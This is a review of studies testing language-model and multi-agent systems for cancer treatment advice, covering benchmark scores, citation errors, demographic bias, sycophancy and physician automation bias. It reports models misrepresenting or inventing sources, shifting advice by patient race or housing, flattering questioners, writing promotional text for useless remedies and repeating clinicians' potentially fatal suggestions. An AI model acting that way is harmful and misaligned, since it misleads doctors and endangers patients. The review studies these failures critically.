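*Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026) tests designs in which several agents work on one patient's case. A coordinating agent passes the case to four others, which cover drugs, surgery, radiotherapy and further tests. Each of the four can search the web and PubMed, a database of medical papers, and the coordinator combines their advice into a draft. A fact-checking agent then looks for evidence for the draft's claims, corrects inconsistencies and writes the final version. It has no access to the earlier searches or reasoning, so it has to find the evidence again. In the most flexible design, the coordinator creates its own helpers and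 writes their instructions.

But agents that run on the same model are not independent specialists. Liu and colleagues, who built the neuro-oncology system with a safety governor, warn that several agents may repeat one model's conclusion and amplify an early error.

### Seventy-two patients and seven designs

Almeida and colleagues' July 2026 study is the broadest comparison of these designs. It covers 72 patients with invasive breast cancer from a private clinic in Curitiba, Brazil, with 18 at each of the four stages. Five medical students, supervised by a physician, wrote the case summaries. The study included only records with sufficient information and a clear decision by the treating oncologist, so it does not test how the systems handle missing facts.

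The answers earned or lost points on 1,147 criteria, between 11 and 27 per patient. Each criterion *j* carries *p*ⱼ points, from −10 to +10, and *I*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. The score for one patient is

s = Σ *I*ⱼ*p*ⱼ / Σ max(0, *p*ⱼ)

An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the total of the positive points. For the 54-year-old woman with a small HER2-positive cancer and clear lymph nodes, if she had breast-conserving surgery, the criteria might give 10 points for chemotherapy with trastuzumab, 6 for radiotherapy, 4 for a heart scan before trastuzumab, and −8 for removing the rest of her armpit lymph nodes. An answer that recommends the drugs, the heart scan and the unnecessary operation, but omits radiotherapy, scores (10 + 4 − 8) / (10 + 6 + 4), or 0.30. Without the operation, it would score 0.70. The overall score is the average across patients.

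The best system, which used Claude Opus 4.8 with helpers it created and a fact checker, scored 0.594. This means its average answer earned about 59% of the available points after deductions, but the score does not measure how many patients would have had an acceptable plan. The table gives the other models' scores, calculated by adding up the published figures for the four areas of care. Almeida and colleagues did not run every design with GPT-5.5 because of the cost.

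| Design | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.405 | 0.492 | 0.524 | 0.527 |
| With web search | 0.393 | 0.495 | 0.570 | 0.569 |
| With PubMed search | 0.362 | 0.501 | 0.548 | 0.564 |
| With PubMed search and full papers | 0.399 | 0.504 | 0.545 | – |
| Four fixed helpers | 0.469 | 0.465 | 0.519 | – |
| Four fixed helpers and fact checker | 0.405 | 0.486 | 0.584 | – |
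| Self-made helpers and fact checker | 0.431 | 0.513 | 0.581 | 0.577 |

The most flexible design raised the scores of the two strongest models in the table by 0.05 to 0.06, and web search alone produced most of that gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the oldest model, did worse with any kind of search. Almeida and colleagues suggest that a model has to write good queries, judge the sources and fit the evidence to the patient, and that weaker models lose more from the added complexity than they gain from the information. The fact checker raised the score of Gemini 3.5 Flash with fixed helpers by 0.065 but lowered that of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.064. Small differences in the table mean little, since the published uncertainty for the best system alone is ±0.025. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3.5 Flash, without any tools, added 0.119, about twice as much as any design change added for either model.

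It is unclear how much Claude Opus 4.8 gained, because the published breakdown for Claude alone seems to cover one patient instead of all 72. It gives exactly 0 for further tests, and its other three figures equal 5/22, 3/22 and 4/22 to three decimal places. A single patient with 22 points available would produce this pattern, but an average over 72 patients almost never would.

The most flexible design raised GPT-5.5's score by 0.050, of which 0.043 came from criteria about further tests. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the gain was 0.057, of which 0.039 came from those criteria. Advice on drugs improved slightly, and advice on surgery and radiotherapy hardly changed. So the tools mostly helped with omissions like those in the nasopharyngeal study, where models left out a third of the required tests, and did much less to improve the choice of treatment.

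The systems also did worse in stages II and III. The average across all models and designs was 0.545 for stage I, 0.481 for stage II, 0.441 for stage III and 0.534 for stage IV. Almeida and colleagues point to the greater variety of treatment decisions in stages II and III, where doctors must decide the order of drugs and surgery and whether radiotherapy is needed. With 18 patients per stage, a few difficult cases could explain some of the difference.

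Language models wrote and applied the criteria behind all these scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote them after receiving the case summary, the oncologist's actual decisions and access to web and PubMed searches. It was also one of the models under test, so the criteria may have favoured its answers. The systems with search tools may also have found the same pages as Gemini did when writing the criteria, which would raise their scores without improving their advice. Almeida and colleagues did not compare the criteria with any written by doctors, and they acknowledge that the criteria could contain omissions and badly chosen weights. No oncologist answered the cases under the same scoring, so there is no human score to compare with 0.594.

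### What the oncologist found in ten answers

An oncologist also checked every claim in ten answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash with self-made helpers and a fact checker.

| Error | Number in ten answers |
|---|---|
| Right recommendation, wrong reason | 17 |
| Wrong or imprecise recommendation | 15 |
| Real source, but a false claim about it | 12 |
| Missing recommendation | 12 |
| Overconfident statement | 8 |
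| Incomplete reason | 5 |
| Outdated claim | 4 |
| Invented source | 2 |

Wrong and missing recommendations make up 27 of the 75 errors, or nearly three per answer. All ten answers had already been through a fact checker that could search the web and PubMed. The single reviewer did not grade the errors by harm, so the 15 wrong or imprecise recommendations may range from a dangerous drug to a badly chosen scan interval. Even so, a doctor probably could not safely act on such an answer without checking it.

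The check took 15 hours and 45 minutes, or about an hour and a half per patient (range 45 minutes to two and a half hours). That is far more time than a tumour board can spend on one case. A doctor who wanted only to confirm the main treatment would need less time, but would probably miss many of the errors in the reasons and citations.

Invented sources seem to be the easier part of the citation problem to fix. In Berman (2025), *Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards*, 17% of the system's references did not exist, even though it had retrieved real papers from PubMed. The system used Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. Software can now look up every title and reject those it cannot find.

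Misused sources are harder to detect than invented ones, because someone has to read the source, and they make the advice look better supported than it is. In Ferber and colleagues' system, GPT-4 cited numbered passages from the system's own library, which leaves little room for invented titles. Yet of its 257 citations, 59 were irrelevant to the statement they were meant to support and 4 contradicted it, so about a quarter were of no use to a reader checking the advice. In the breast cancer answers, false claims about real sources outnumbered invented sources by six to one.

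### Two systems with much larger gains

Ferber and colleagues reported a far bigger improvement than Almeida and colleagues. They wrote 20 fictional cases, mainly of cancers of the digestive system, and listed 109 treatments, tests and other points that good answers should contain. GPT-4 supplied 30.3% of these points alone and 87.2% with tools and retrieval. Four clinicians checked the 245 statements in the answers produced with tools and retrieval, and judged 223 correct, 16 wrong and 6 potentially harmful.

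Much of the gain came from how the cases were built. Important facts were in scans and tissue images, which GPT-4 needed the tools to read. Without the tools it could not detect that a tumour had grown, and its answers sometimes relied on the wrong course of disease. In the Brazilian study the summary already contained the findings, so the tools could add only published evidence. Ferber and colleagues did not test the guideline search separately from the other tools, so their result mainly shows the value of supplying missing facts about the patient. The result also comes from a much weaker generation of models. Still, the review *Precision oncology* described it in May 2026 as the only direct evidence for truly autonomous agents in cancer care.

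A stronger test followed in June 2026. Zoller, Kalz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent*, describe HemaGuide, a system for blood cancers that can run on a hospital's own computer. It first sorts the facts from the board's documents into a fixed form. Then it sends the case down one of three routes:

- For a standard case, the model receives the complete guideline flowchart for the disease and must state which branches it followed.
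- For a complicated case, it also receives similar patients from a store of more than 2,000 past board discussions, along with recent research.
- If the case includes genetic results for a molecular board, the system looks up the mutations in specialist databases and scores how likely each is to drive the cancer.

Zoller and colleagues scored HemaGuide's agreement with the tumour board out of 10, with up to 4 points for the drugs, 2 for the aim of treatment and 4 for dosing and attention to the patient's risks. A score of 8 or more counted as agreement. In 555 cases from a Munich hospital that had no part in building the case store, HemaGuide agreed with the board in 454 (81.8%). In a month-long trial in Heidelberg, it produced its advice the day before the board met, and the board decided without seeing it. HemaGuide and the board agreed in 53 of 64 cases (82.8%), with a plausible range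 of about 72% to 90%. HemaGuide invented a drug, a clinical fact or a past treatment in 2 of 664 cases, a total that includes both sets and 45 earlier cases.

These are the best results so far for a system of this kind, and the Heidelberg design rules out any influence of the advice on the board. But the researchers had removed 28 of the 92 Heidelberg cases and 150 of the 705 Munich cases, including 87 from Munich that lacked diagnostic information, so the figures apply to fairly complete cases. In 57% of the disagreements with the board in Munich, but only 4 of 11 in Heidelberg, HemaGuide had chosen another regimen that the guidelines allow. The other disagreements included overtreatment, undertreatment and missed contraindications.

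It is also unclear how much of the success comes from the added components, because the Munich and Heidelberg trials did not test the plain model. In a smaller test, the plain model agreed with the board in none of 15 cases and the full system in 13. The zero probably exaggerates the model's weakness. On other complex cases, rated for agreement on a five-point scale, a plain model gave adequate advice in roughly 4 to 8 of every 15. HemaGuide still did much better, with adequate advice in about 12.

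Treating blood cancers is a different problem from adjuvant treatment, because there is usually no tumour to remove and the main treatment is itself a course of drugs. It is also unknown whether patients would live longer if their doctors used HemaGuide. The team is preparing a clinical trial, according to the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) press release *New AI system provides treatment recommendations for complex blood cancers*.

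### The right text and the wrong patient

Retrieved guidelines help most when the answer is written in them. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) cites a system for interpreting hepatitis C guidelines whose accuracy rose from 43% to 99% with retrieval. *MDIA* (2026) cites another, for NICE guidelines, that scored 99.5% for faithfulness. That score measures whether the answer matches the passages the system retrieved, not whether those passages fit the patient.

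In Zoller and colleagues' test of 15 cases, the model with only the guideline flowchart agreed with the board in all five standard cases but in just one of the five complicated ones. Agreement in the complicated cases rose to four of five when the model also received past cases, research and a fuller statement of the clinical question. Five cases per group is very few, but the pattern is expected, because a flowchart gives a doctor little direction when the patient has already had the treatments on it.

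Retrieval reduced but did not remove models' errors in a test on breast cancer after surgery, which the guidelines cover in detail. Dhiman, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System*, gave two models the five closest passages from three NICE guidelines for each of six simulated cases. Without the passages, both models wrote incomplete plans and cited guidelines for content they do not contain. With the passages, the models still found only 33% to 61% of the treatments and other steps in the team's plan, depending on the model and the prompt. Of the steps they suggested, 56% to 73% were not in the team's plan, although experts judged about half or more of these additional steps appropriate.

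The search itself may explain part of the shortfall. A single query built from the whole case has to find text on surgery, drugs, radiotherapy and genetic testing, and the five passages it returns can easily miss one of these topics. Splitting the question first, as Ferber and colleagues did, should help. The three guidelines also exclude NICE's appraisals of individual drugs, which Dhiman and colleagues list among the guidance that a breast cancer team needs.

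A model can find the right text and still misuse it. *When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 639 questions based on published reports of unusual cases, only 12 of them in oncology. GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly from memory and about 82% with retrieved reports. Most of the search methods tested ranked the right report first less than half the time. But the models made many errors even when given the report that contained the answer. In more than 40% of these errors by the leading general models, the model did a different task from the one asked, such as adding later treatments when the question asked only for the next step. In others, it chose an action from the wrong stage of care or left out a condition the report placed on the treatment. These shares are approximate because a language model classified the errors, with spot checks by the researchers.

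The same mistakes are easy to make with adjuvant treatment. Guidelines recommend trastuzumab emtansine, which joins trastuzumab to a chemotherapy drug, for patients with HER2-positive breast cancer who still have tumour at surgery after preoperative drug treatment. The 54-year-old woman had surgery first, but a model that misses this requirement could still recommend the drug for her and cite a real guideline passage that recommends it for other patients.

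Retrieval can also make a misread record more convincing. If the summary wrongly gives her cancer as HER2-negative, the system will fetch the guideline for triple-negative cancer and quote it accurately. Each agent will plan for the wrong disease, and a fact checker that compares the draft with the literature will find nothing to correct. To catch the mistake, the system would have to search her documents and find the one-line addendum. *Evaluation of ONCOTIMIA* (Lorenzo, Montaña-Méndez and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval from patient documents on ten synthetic lung cancer cases, and the best of six models filled in 80% of the fields on the tumour board's form correctly. At that rate, searching the record would add errors, and a doctor would still have to check the pathology report.

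## Does the advice change with who the patient is or how the question is put?

A language model can have the right facts and the right guideline and still give different advice to two patients with the same disease. One cause is bias by patient group, where the advice varies with race, sex, income, insurance or housing without medical justification. Another is the wording of the question, especially when the person asking reveals which answer they expect. Both differ from a general lean in one direction, which could affect every group alike, such as GPT-4's tendency in Siena to recommend more radiotherapy than the board.

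### Changing one fact about the patient

Researchers test for group bias by giving a model the same case several times, editing the case summary to change only one attribute of the patient. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* points out that this comparison is impossible with real patients, because the same person cannot be both insured and uninsured when the doctor decides.

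Two versions of a summary describe the same 62-year-old man with glioblastoma and a Karnofsky score of 90, but one says he lives in his own flat and the other says he lives in temporary housing. The standard treatment in both cases is 30 sessions of radiotherapy with temozolomide. If the model recommends this for the first version but only 15 sessions for the second because he "may miss appointments", the difference is bias, since the 15-session course is meant for older patients and nothing in the summary suggests he would miss any appointments. If the model recommends the full course for both and adds help with transport for the man in temporary housing, the treatment is the same and the addition is good care. If the second version also lowered his Karnofsky score to 40, the pair could not be used to test for bias, because the lower score could justify different treatment by itself.

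A single pair of answers proves little, because models often answer the same question differently when asked again. If a model recommends the short course in 10% of runs regardless of housing, the two answers will differ in 18% of pairs (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, call this rate the noise floor. They cite a test in which a clinical agent given the same prompt twice changed its action in 8.7% of pairs, and in 17.9% when the decision concerned caution with controlled drugs. *Implicit Bias* therefore goes too far in stating that any difference within a pair must come from the changed attribute. Repeated runs are more convincing. If the man in his own flat gets the full course in 19 of 20 runs and the man in temporary housing in 12 of 20, a gap at least this large would arise by chance only about 2% of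 the time.

### Tests in cancer care

There is little evidence from oncology. An abstract for a project of the US National Cancer Institute, *Stress Testing Open-Source Language Models on Head and Neck Oncology Cohorts*, describes demographic bias in cancer decisions as underexplored. The most relevant test concerns surgery rather than adjuvant treatment. In *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to act as a medical reviewer for an insurance company with limited resources. Each patient was due to have part of the tongue removed for cancer. The model had to approve either a free flap, in which surgeons rebuild the tongue with tissue and blood vessels from the forearm, or a simpler and cheaper skin graft.

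The table shows how often GPT-4o approved the free flap, in per cent, with 100 runs per profile.

| Patient | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 30 | 60 | 30 | 36 | 73 |
| Woman, 30 | 54 | 36 | 37 | 71 |
| Man, 60 | 49 | 44 | 38 | 48 |
| Woman, 60 | 43 | 34 | 28 | 38 |
| Aged 30, high social status | 24 | 57 | 34 | 40 |
| Aged 30, low social status | 39 | 44 | 38 | 45 |

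The gap between White and Black men is 30 percentage points at age 30, far more than chance would explain, but 5 points at age 60, which could easily be chance. When the profile also gave social status, the order reversed, and high-status Black patients got the flap more than twice as often as White ones. Wu and colleagues write that high-status Asian patients did best in this part of the study, but their table does not support this or show a consistent advantage for high status. Results by postcode were also mixed. Approval averaged 44% in five rich areas and 36% in five poor ones, but the highest rate, 64%, was for a poor part of Los Angeles. GPT-4o's answers clearly changed with details that should not have mattered, but not consistently enough to predict which group would lose.

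The prompt may also have encouraged GPT-4o to favour one patient over another by describing two at once, whereas a doctor asking about adjuvant treatment would normally describe only one. This would explain why Wu and colleagues count 19,900 queries, exactly 100 for each of the 199 possible pairs of profiles within their four experiments, and why they mention randomising the order of patients.

Their most useful result comes from a second prompt, which added the size and position of the expected defect. GPT-4o then approved the flap in 98% to 100% of runs for every combination of race and the other attributes tested with it. However, the new prompt also stated that the flap would give better function, which nearly gave away the answer. Approval still differed by substance use, from 100% for patients who did not smoke, drink heavily or use drugs to 90% for smokers, 77% for heavy drinkers and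 60% for users of illicit drugs. Some of this gap may not be bias, since substance use can affect healing and aftercare. But GPT-4o had earlier cited poor wound healing as a reason for the flap in some patients and against it in others, which makes its medical explanation hard to believe.

The other evidence that includes cancer patients comes from pain treatment. Leyfman's *Socio-Demographic Gaps in Pain Management Guided by Large Language Models* summarises a study of ten models and 1,000 cases of acute pain, half of them labelled as cancer cases. The models tended to class patients with low incomes or no job as high risk and to recommend fewer opioids for them.

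Young and Matthews found no significant differences in models' answers by the patient's race or sex. In November 2026 they tested 17 models in 24 configurations on six cases of their own and 50 written by a clinician, 20 of which concerned cancer pain. They gave the patient's race and sex either directly or through a name such as Lakisha Washington or Greg Baker. None of 1,386 comparisons with a White man was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. On the clinician's cases, the models' ratings of pain on a scale from 0 to 10 differed by less than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons. The opioid results are less certain, because in an earlier part of the study they could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

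The two pain studies can both be right, since Young and Matthews did not vary income or employment. The largest differences they found were between models, so a hospital's choice of model could affect a patient's pain treatment far more than his race. For the same White male patient, one configuration recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%.

### Larger tests outside oncology

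In the largest test, which used emergency medicine, researchers gave nine models 1,000 cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended urgent care or invasive procedures more often for Black and homeless patients than for the reference group. They also recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often for some lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender patients, and advanced imaging more often for people with high incomes. Bias can therefore lead to overtreatment as well as undertreatment.

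*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI*, a later study, applied the same kind of test to OpenEvidence, which bases its answers on retrieved medical literature. In 100 emergency cases with 20 patient labels, OpenEvidence's advice was consistent on urgency, tests and treatment, but not on mental health screening. This fits the result from tongue surgery, where the gaps by race appeared when the prompt left the choice open. If the same holds for adjuvant treatment, bias is less likely in the standard treatment of a fit patient with glioblastoma than in stage II colon cancer or a grade 2 meningioma, where guidelines leave more to judgement. This needs testing, since the study covered a single system and its cases were not about cancer.

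The evidence does not show that bias disappears with newer models. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* added demographic details to questions about dental X-rays. The treatment plan changed in 9.0% of comparisons for GPT-5.4, 4.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of these changes may be noise, but GPT-5.4's stated confidence changed in 45.6% of comparisons, which could mislead a doctor who uses it to decide what to check. Results also differ by task. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a test of three Chinese models, Qwen recommended transfer more often for uninsured patients and rated women's need for pain medication lower. A systematic review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, found 11 studies of racial and ethnic bias, some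 of which reported little or none.

Deleting race from the case summary would be only a partial remedy. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that models infer users' identity from their writing and change their medical advice accordingly. Pasting in a patient's message would expose the writing style that a doctor's summary would hide.

### Age and frailty

When the test changes a patient's race or housing, the recommended treatment should usually stay the same. Age is harder to test because it can rightly change the treatment. If the man with glioblastoma were 74 instead of 62, reducing his radiotherapy from 30 sessions to 15 would follow the guideline. A model that gave the same answer at both ages might therefore be worse than one that changed its answer.

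One test changes the patient's age only where the recommendation should stay the same. A man with the same Karnofsky score and no other illnesses should get the same advice at 52 and at 62. A second test keeps the patient's age at 74 and changes his fitness. If a model recommends the treatment meant for a frail man of 74 to a fit one, it is using age as a substitute for fitness.

Whether a patient is described as frail also depends on someone's judgement. If doctors describe poorer patients as frail more readily, the model may follow the guideline and still recommend less treatment for them. The changed-attribute test would miss this because it holds the word "frail" constant.

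### When the questioner already holds a view

Models can also change their answers to suit the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models from six companies for sycophancy between March and September 2025. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded.

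Kouzy and colleagues varied the treatment, whether the questioner was for or against it, and whether the five scripted messages arrived in one conversation or in five separate chats. They tested 15 standard treatments, such as chemotherapy and mastectomy, and 15 alternative ones, such as laetrile and colloidal silver. The questioner, written as a patient or member of the public rather than a clinician, first asked about the treatment, then mentioned a friend's experience, sought confirmation that the treatment was safe or dangerous, thanked the model for advice it might not have given, and finally asked for promotional text for a blog. GPT-5-mini scored the answers on a 12-point scale. A set of answers counted as unsafe if it scored 5 or less or contained a critical failure, such as endorsing something harmful.

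| Treatment | Questioner's view | Unsafe conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative | For | 50 of 324 (15.4%) |
| Alternative | Against | 5 of 319 (1.6%) |
| Standard | Against | 43 of 320 (13.4%) |
| Standard | For | 27 of 309 (8.7%) |

Overall, 14.4% of conversations were unsafe when the questioner's view went against the evidence, and 5.1% were when it agreed. For standard treatments alone, which include the usual adjuvant ones, the gap was smaller and could be due to chance (P = 0.06). The study is therefore stronger evidence that a model would help someone promote laetrile than that it would encourage a frightened patient to refuse chemotherapy.

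The request for promotional text also had a large influence on the result, since at least 105 of the 125 unsafe conversations contained promotional text that counted as a critical failure. Writing an advertisement for a useless treatment is harmful, but it is a different failure from changing the medical advice. When the questioner held a mistaken view, the score for accuracy about the evidence fell only from 2.80 to 2.68 out of 3, and the models were better at challenging the friend's story.

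Safety also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash each had one unsafe conversation in about 120, while the small Gemma 3 4B had 42 in 118. When all five messages came in one chat, 5.2% of conversations were unsafe, against 14.7% otherwise, perhaps because thanking a model for its advice makes little sense in a new chat. Another weakness is the automated scoring, which matched the agreed human classification in only 72.7% of test conversations and tended to be too generous. Humans judged only two of those test conversations unsafe.

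### When a doctor states a preferred plan

A doctor's prompt is likely to be subtler, such as "62-year-old with glioblastoma, planning radiotherapy alone, do you agree?" The best evidence on such prompts comes from diagnosis. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested eight models, in 21 configurations, on 61 difficult published cases. Each model answered first from the case alone, then again with a clinician's views attached and an instruction to do its own analysis.

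When the clinician's list of diagnoses left out the right one, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, 10.4 for GPT-5 without reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 for GPT-5 with more reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. When the clinician's list included the right diagnosis, every configuration improved, by 20.4 points on average, but some of that gain probably came from copying the list.

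The models also repeated harmful next steps suggested by the clinician. Over 20 runs per case, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal suggestions at least once, compared with 25.9% for GPT-5 and 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, both at their highest reasoning settings. The newer models' rates are much lower, but still hardly safe for a hospital.

A model that resists pressure can also be harder for a physician to correct. Lopez and colleagues also challenged the models' first answers. GPT-4o deferred to the clinician in 100% of cases when the clinician was right and 97% when the clinician was wrong. GPT-5 with reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis in only about 6% to 7% of cases, but it also accepted a valid correction in only about 27%. A doctor who finds a mistake in such a model's treatment plan may have to overrule it, because explaining the mistake may not change the answer.

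Models are more likely to adopt a patient's mistaken belief when it is plausible. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) put models under three rounds of pressure from a patient with a wrong belief about the diagnosis. The models adopted the belief in 23.2% of cases overall and in 32.1% when it was close to the truth. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted a close but wrong belief in only 15.7% of cases, but it changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%, often to something the patient had not suggested. Most disagreements about adjuvant treatment are similarly close, such as whether to add oxaliplatin or whether to observe a meningioma for another six months.

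A doctor who states a plan first therefore learns less from the model's agreement. Suppose the doctor's plan is right in 90% of cases. A model that has not seen the plan recommends the same one in 85% of cases where the plan is right and 15% of cases where it is wrong. Agreement then raises the probability that the plan is right to 0.765 / 0.78, or 98%. If the model sees the plan first and endorses 97% of the right plans and 60% of the wrong ones, agreement raises the probability only to 94%. The model agrees more often, but the share of approved plans that are wrong is about three times as high.

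For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues advise asking for a recommendation before mentioning a plan. If the doctor has to include a plan, stating any doubt about it helps. Adding a sentence such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" restored most or all of the lost accuracy in the three models they tested, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions. Asking as a specialist does not guarantee a more accurate answer either. In *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025), ChatGPT-4o's predictions of drug side effects for people in temporary housing were right 52.6% of the time when the question came from a specialist and 59.4% when it came from a patient.

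### Why audit needs many patients

A doctor who reviews one patient at a time can notice a wrong dose, but not a difference between groups. A model might advise against chemotherapy for a woman with stage II colon cancer but recommend it for the same woman if she had better insurance. The doctor sees only the first recommendation, which may be defensible. The pattern across 500 patients may therefore be unfair even if every recommendation passes review.

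Treatment decisions made by humans also differ by race. HMP Global Learning Network reports that among older people with cancer, 76% of White patients received treatment, compared with 68% of Black patients. Differences in health or preference may explain part of that gap. But a model that agreed perfectly with the doctors would reproduce all of it, so high concordance with a tumour board is not evidence that a model is fair.

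A hospital auditing its ordinary records would need about 490 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size (76% versus 68%). A brain tumour board like Siena's, with about 100 cases a year, would take almost ten years to see that many, even if its patients divided equally between the groups.

The changed-attribute test is much faster because each patient serves as their own comparison. The hospital can take past case summaries, change one attribute and run both versions through the model. Suppose the change turns a recommendation to treat into one not to treat in 9% of cases and does the opposite in 1%, which gives the same net gap of 8 points. About 120 cases would then be enough, which is a little over a year's caseload in Siena. A less stable model would require more cases or several runs of each.

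The test should use the same model, settings and full summaries that the hospital uses in practice. Wu and colleagues' results changed almost completely when they added clinical detail. Young and Matthews found large differences between settings of the same model. They also recommend using several names per group, so that the effect of one name is not mistaken for an effect of race. If the model reads the records itself, the test should cover that step too. Flatiron Health, a company that compiles cancer records for research, found that its model's accuracy in extracting breast cancer diagnoses varied slightly by race and age.

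Replaying old cases tests only the model, but patients receive whatever treatment the doctor decides on after seeing its advice. If doctors correct undertreatment more often for patients who are articulate or well connected, a fair model could still lead to unfair care. To detect this, a hospital has to keep monitoring after deployment, recording the model's advice, the doctor's changes and the final treatment, and comparing them across groups.

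## Do physicians notice when the model is wrong, and do citations help them?

How often doctors change the model's advice does not show whether they changed the right parts. A doctor who changes nothing may have checked every plan and found it sound, or may have stopped checking. The latter is a form of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice over other evidence.

Suppose a model recommends 15 sessions of radiotherapy for the 62-year-old man with glioblastoma, and the reviewing doctor would have correctly chosen the standard 30 on her own. She assumes the model found some sign of frailty in the record and signs the shorter course. A doctor who followed the model because he didn't know the right schedule would leave the patient just as badly off, but he would need knowledge more than scepticism.

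Most experiments on this question concern diagnosis, not treatment after surgery. Most of the randomised ones also used written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out, so they provide little evidence about how doctors review advice between patients.

### Two rates instead of one average

A doctor's average accuracy can rise with a model's help even if she loses some correct answers along the way. Two rates separate the gains from the losses:

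- The **adoption rate** covers cases in which the doctor was wrong at first and the model was right. It is the share in which the doctor switched to the model's answer.
- The **resistance rate** covers cases in which the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. It is the share in which the doctor kept her own answer.

Ideally both would be 100%. A doctor who accepts everything scores 100% and 0%, and one who ignores the model scores 0% and 100%. If only the model is right in *m* cases and only the doctor is right in *d* cases, the advice changes the number of correct answers by

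*A* × *m* − (1 − *R*) × *d*

where *A* is the adoption rate and *R* the resistance rate. With 10 cases of the first kind, 5 of the second and both rates at 60%, the doctor gains six correct answers and loses two.

Studies often use a different denominator, which can make the problem look smaller. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to agree with the AI about whether the share was above 25%. The switch was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. The paper divides the 38 wrong switches by all 560 assessments and reports automation bias of about 7%. But the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so bad advice could not have changed a correct answer.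 When the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong, the expert must have switched more than 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make these wrong switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

### Trained physicians and deliberately flawed advice

The most direct test of whether physicians notice a language model's errors is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary reference sources. Half the physicians were given unaltered recommendations, and the other half were given a set in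 which the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three other physicians then scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. They graded the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

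These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably even larger.

The training did not make these physicians immune to the model's errors, but the trial cannot show whether it helped because, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, there was no untrained comparison group. There was also no group without ChatGPT, which matters more for judging how well physicians review the model's answers. On the three altered cases, one group saw correct answers and the other saw wrong ones. Part of the gap between them may therefore reflect the second group's lack of correct help rather than correct diagnoses it abandoned. The published results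 do not separate these two effects, so they cannot be used to calculate how often physicians adopted or resisted the wrong answers.

Half the cases contained an error, far more than a hospital would accept from a system in clinical use. Rarer errors would harm fewer patients, but doctors might also be less alert to them. The trial's registration, reproduced by MedPath, lists time pressure, long shifts and fatigue among the factors that can worsen automation bias. The participants had more than 12 minutes per case, which is more time than many tumour boards have.

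Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, respectively.

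Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert, so the problem may not be specific to AI. A confident colleague at a tumour board can presumably mislead the others in the same way, although they can ask him what he saw on the scan.

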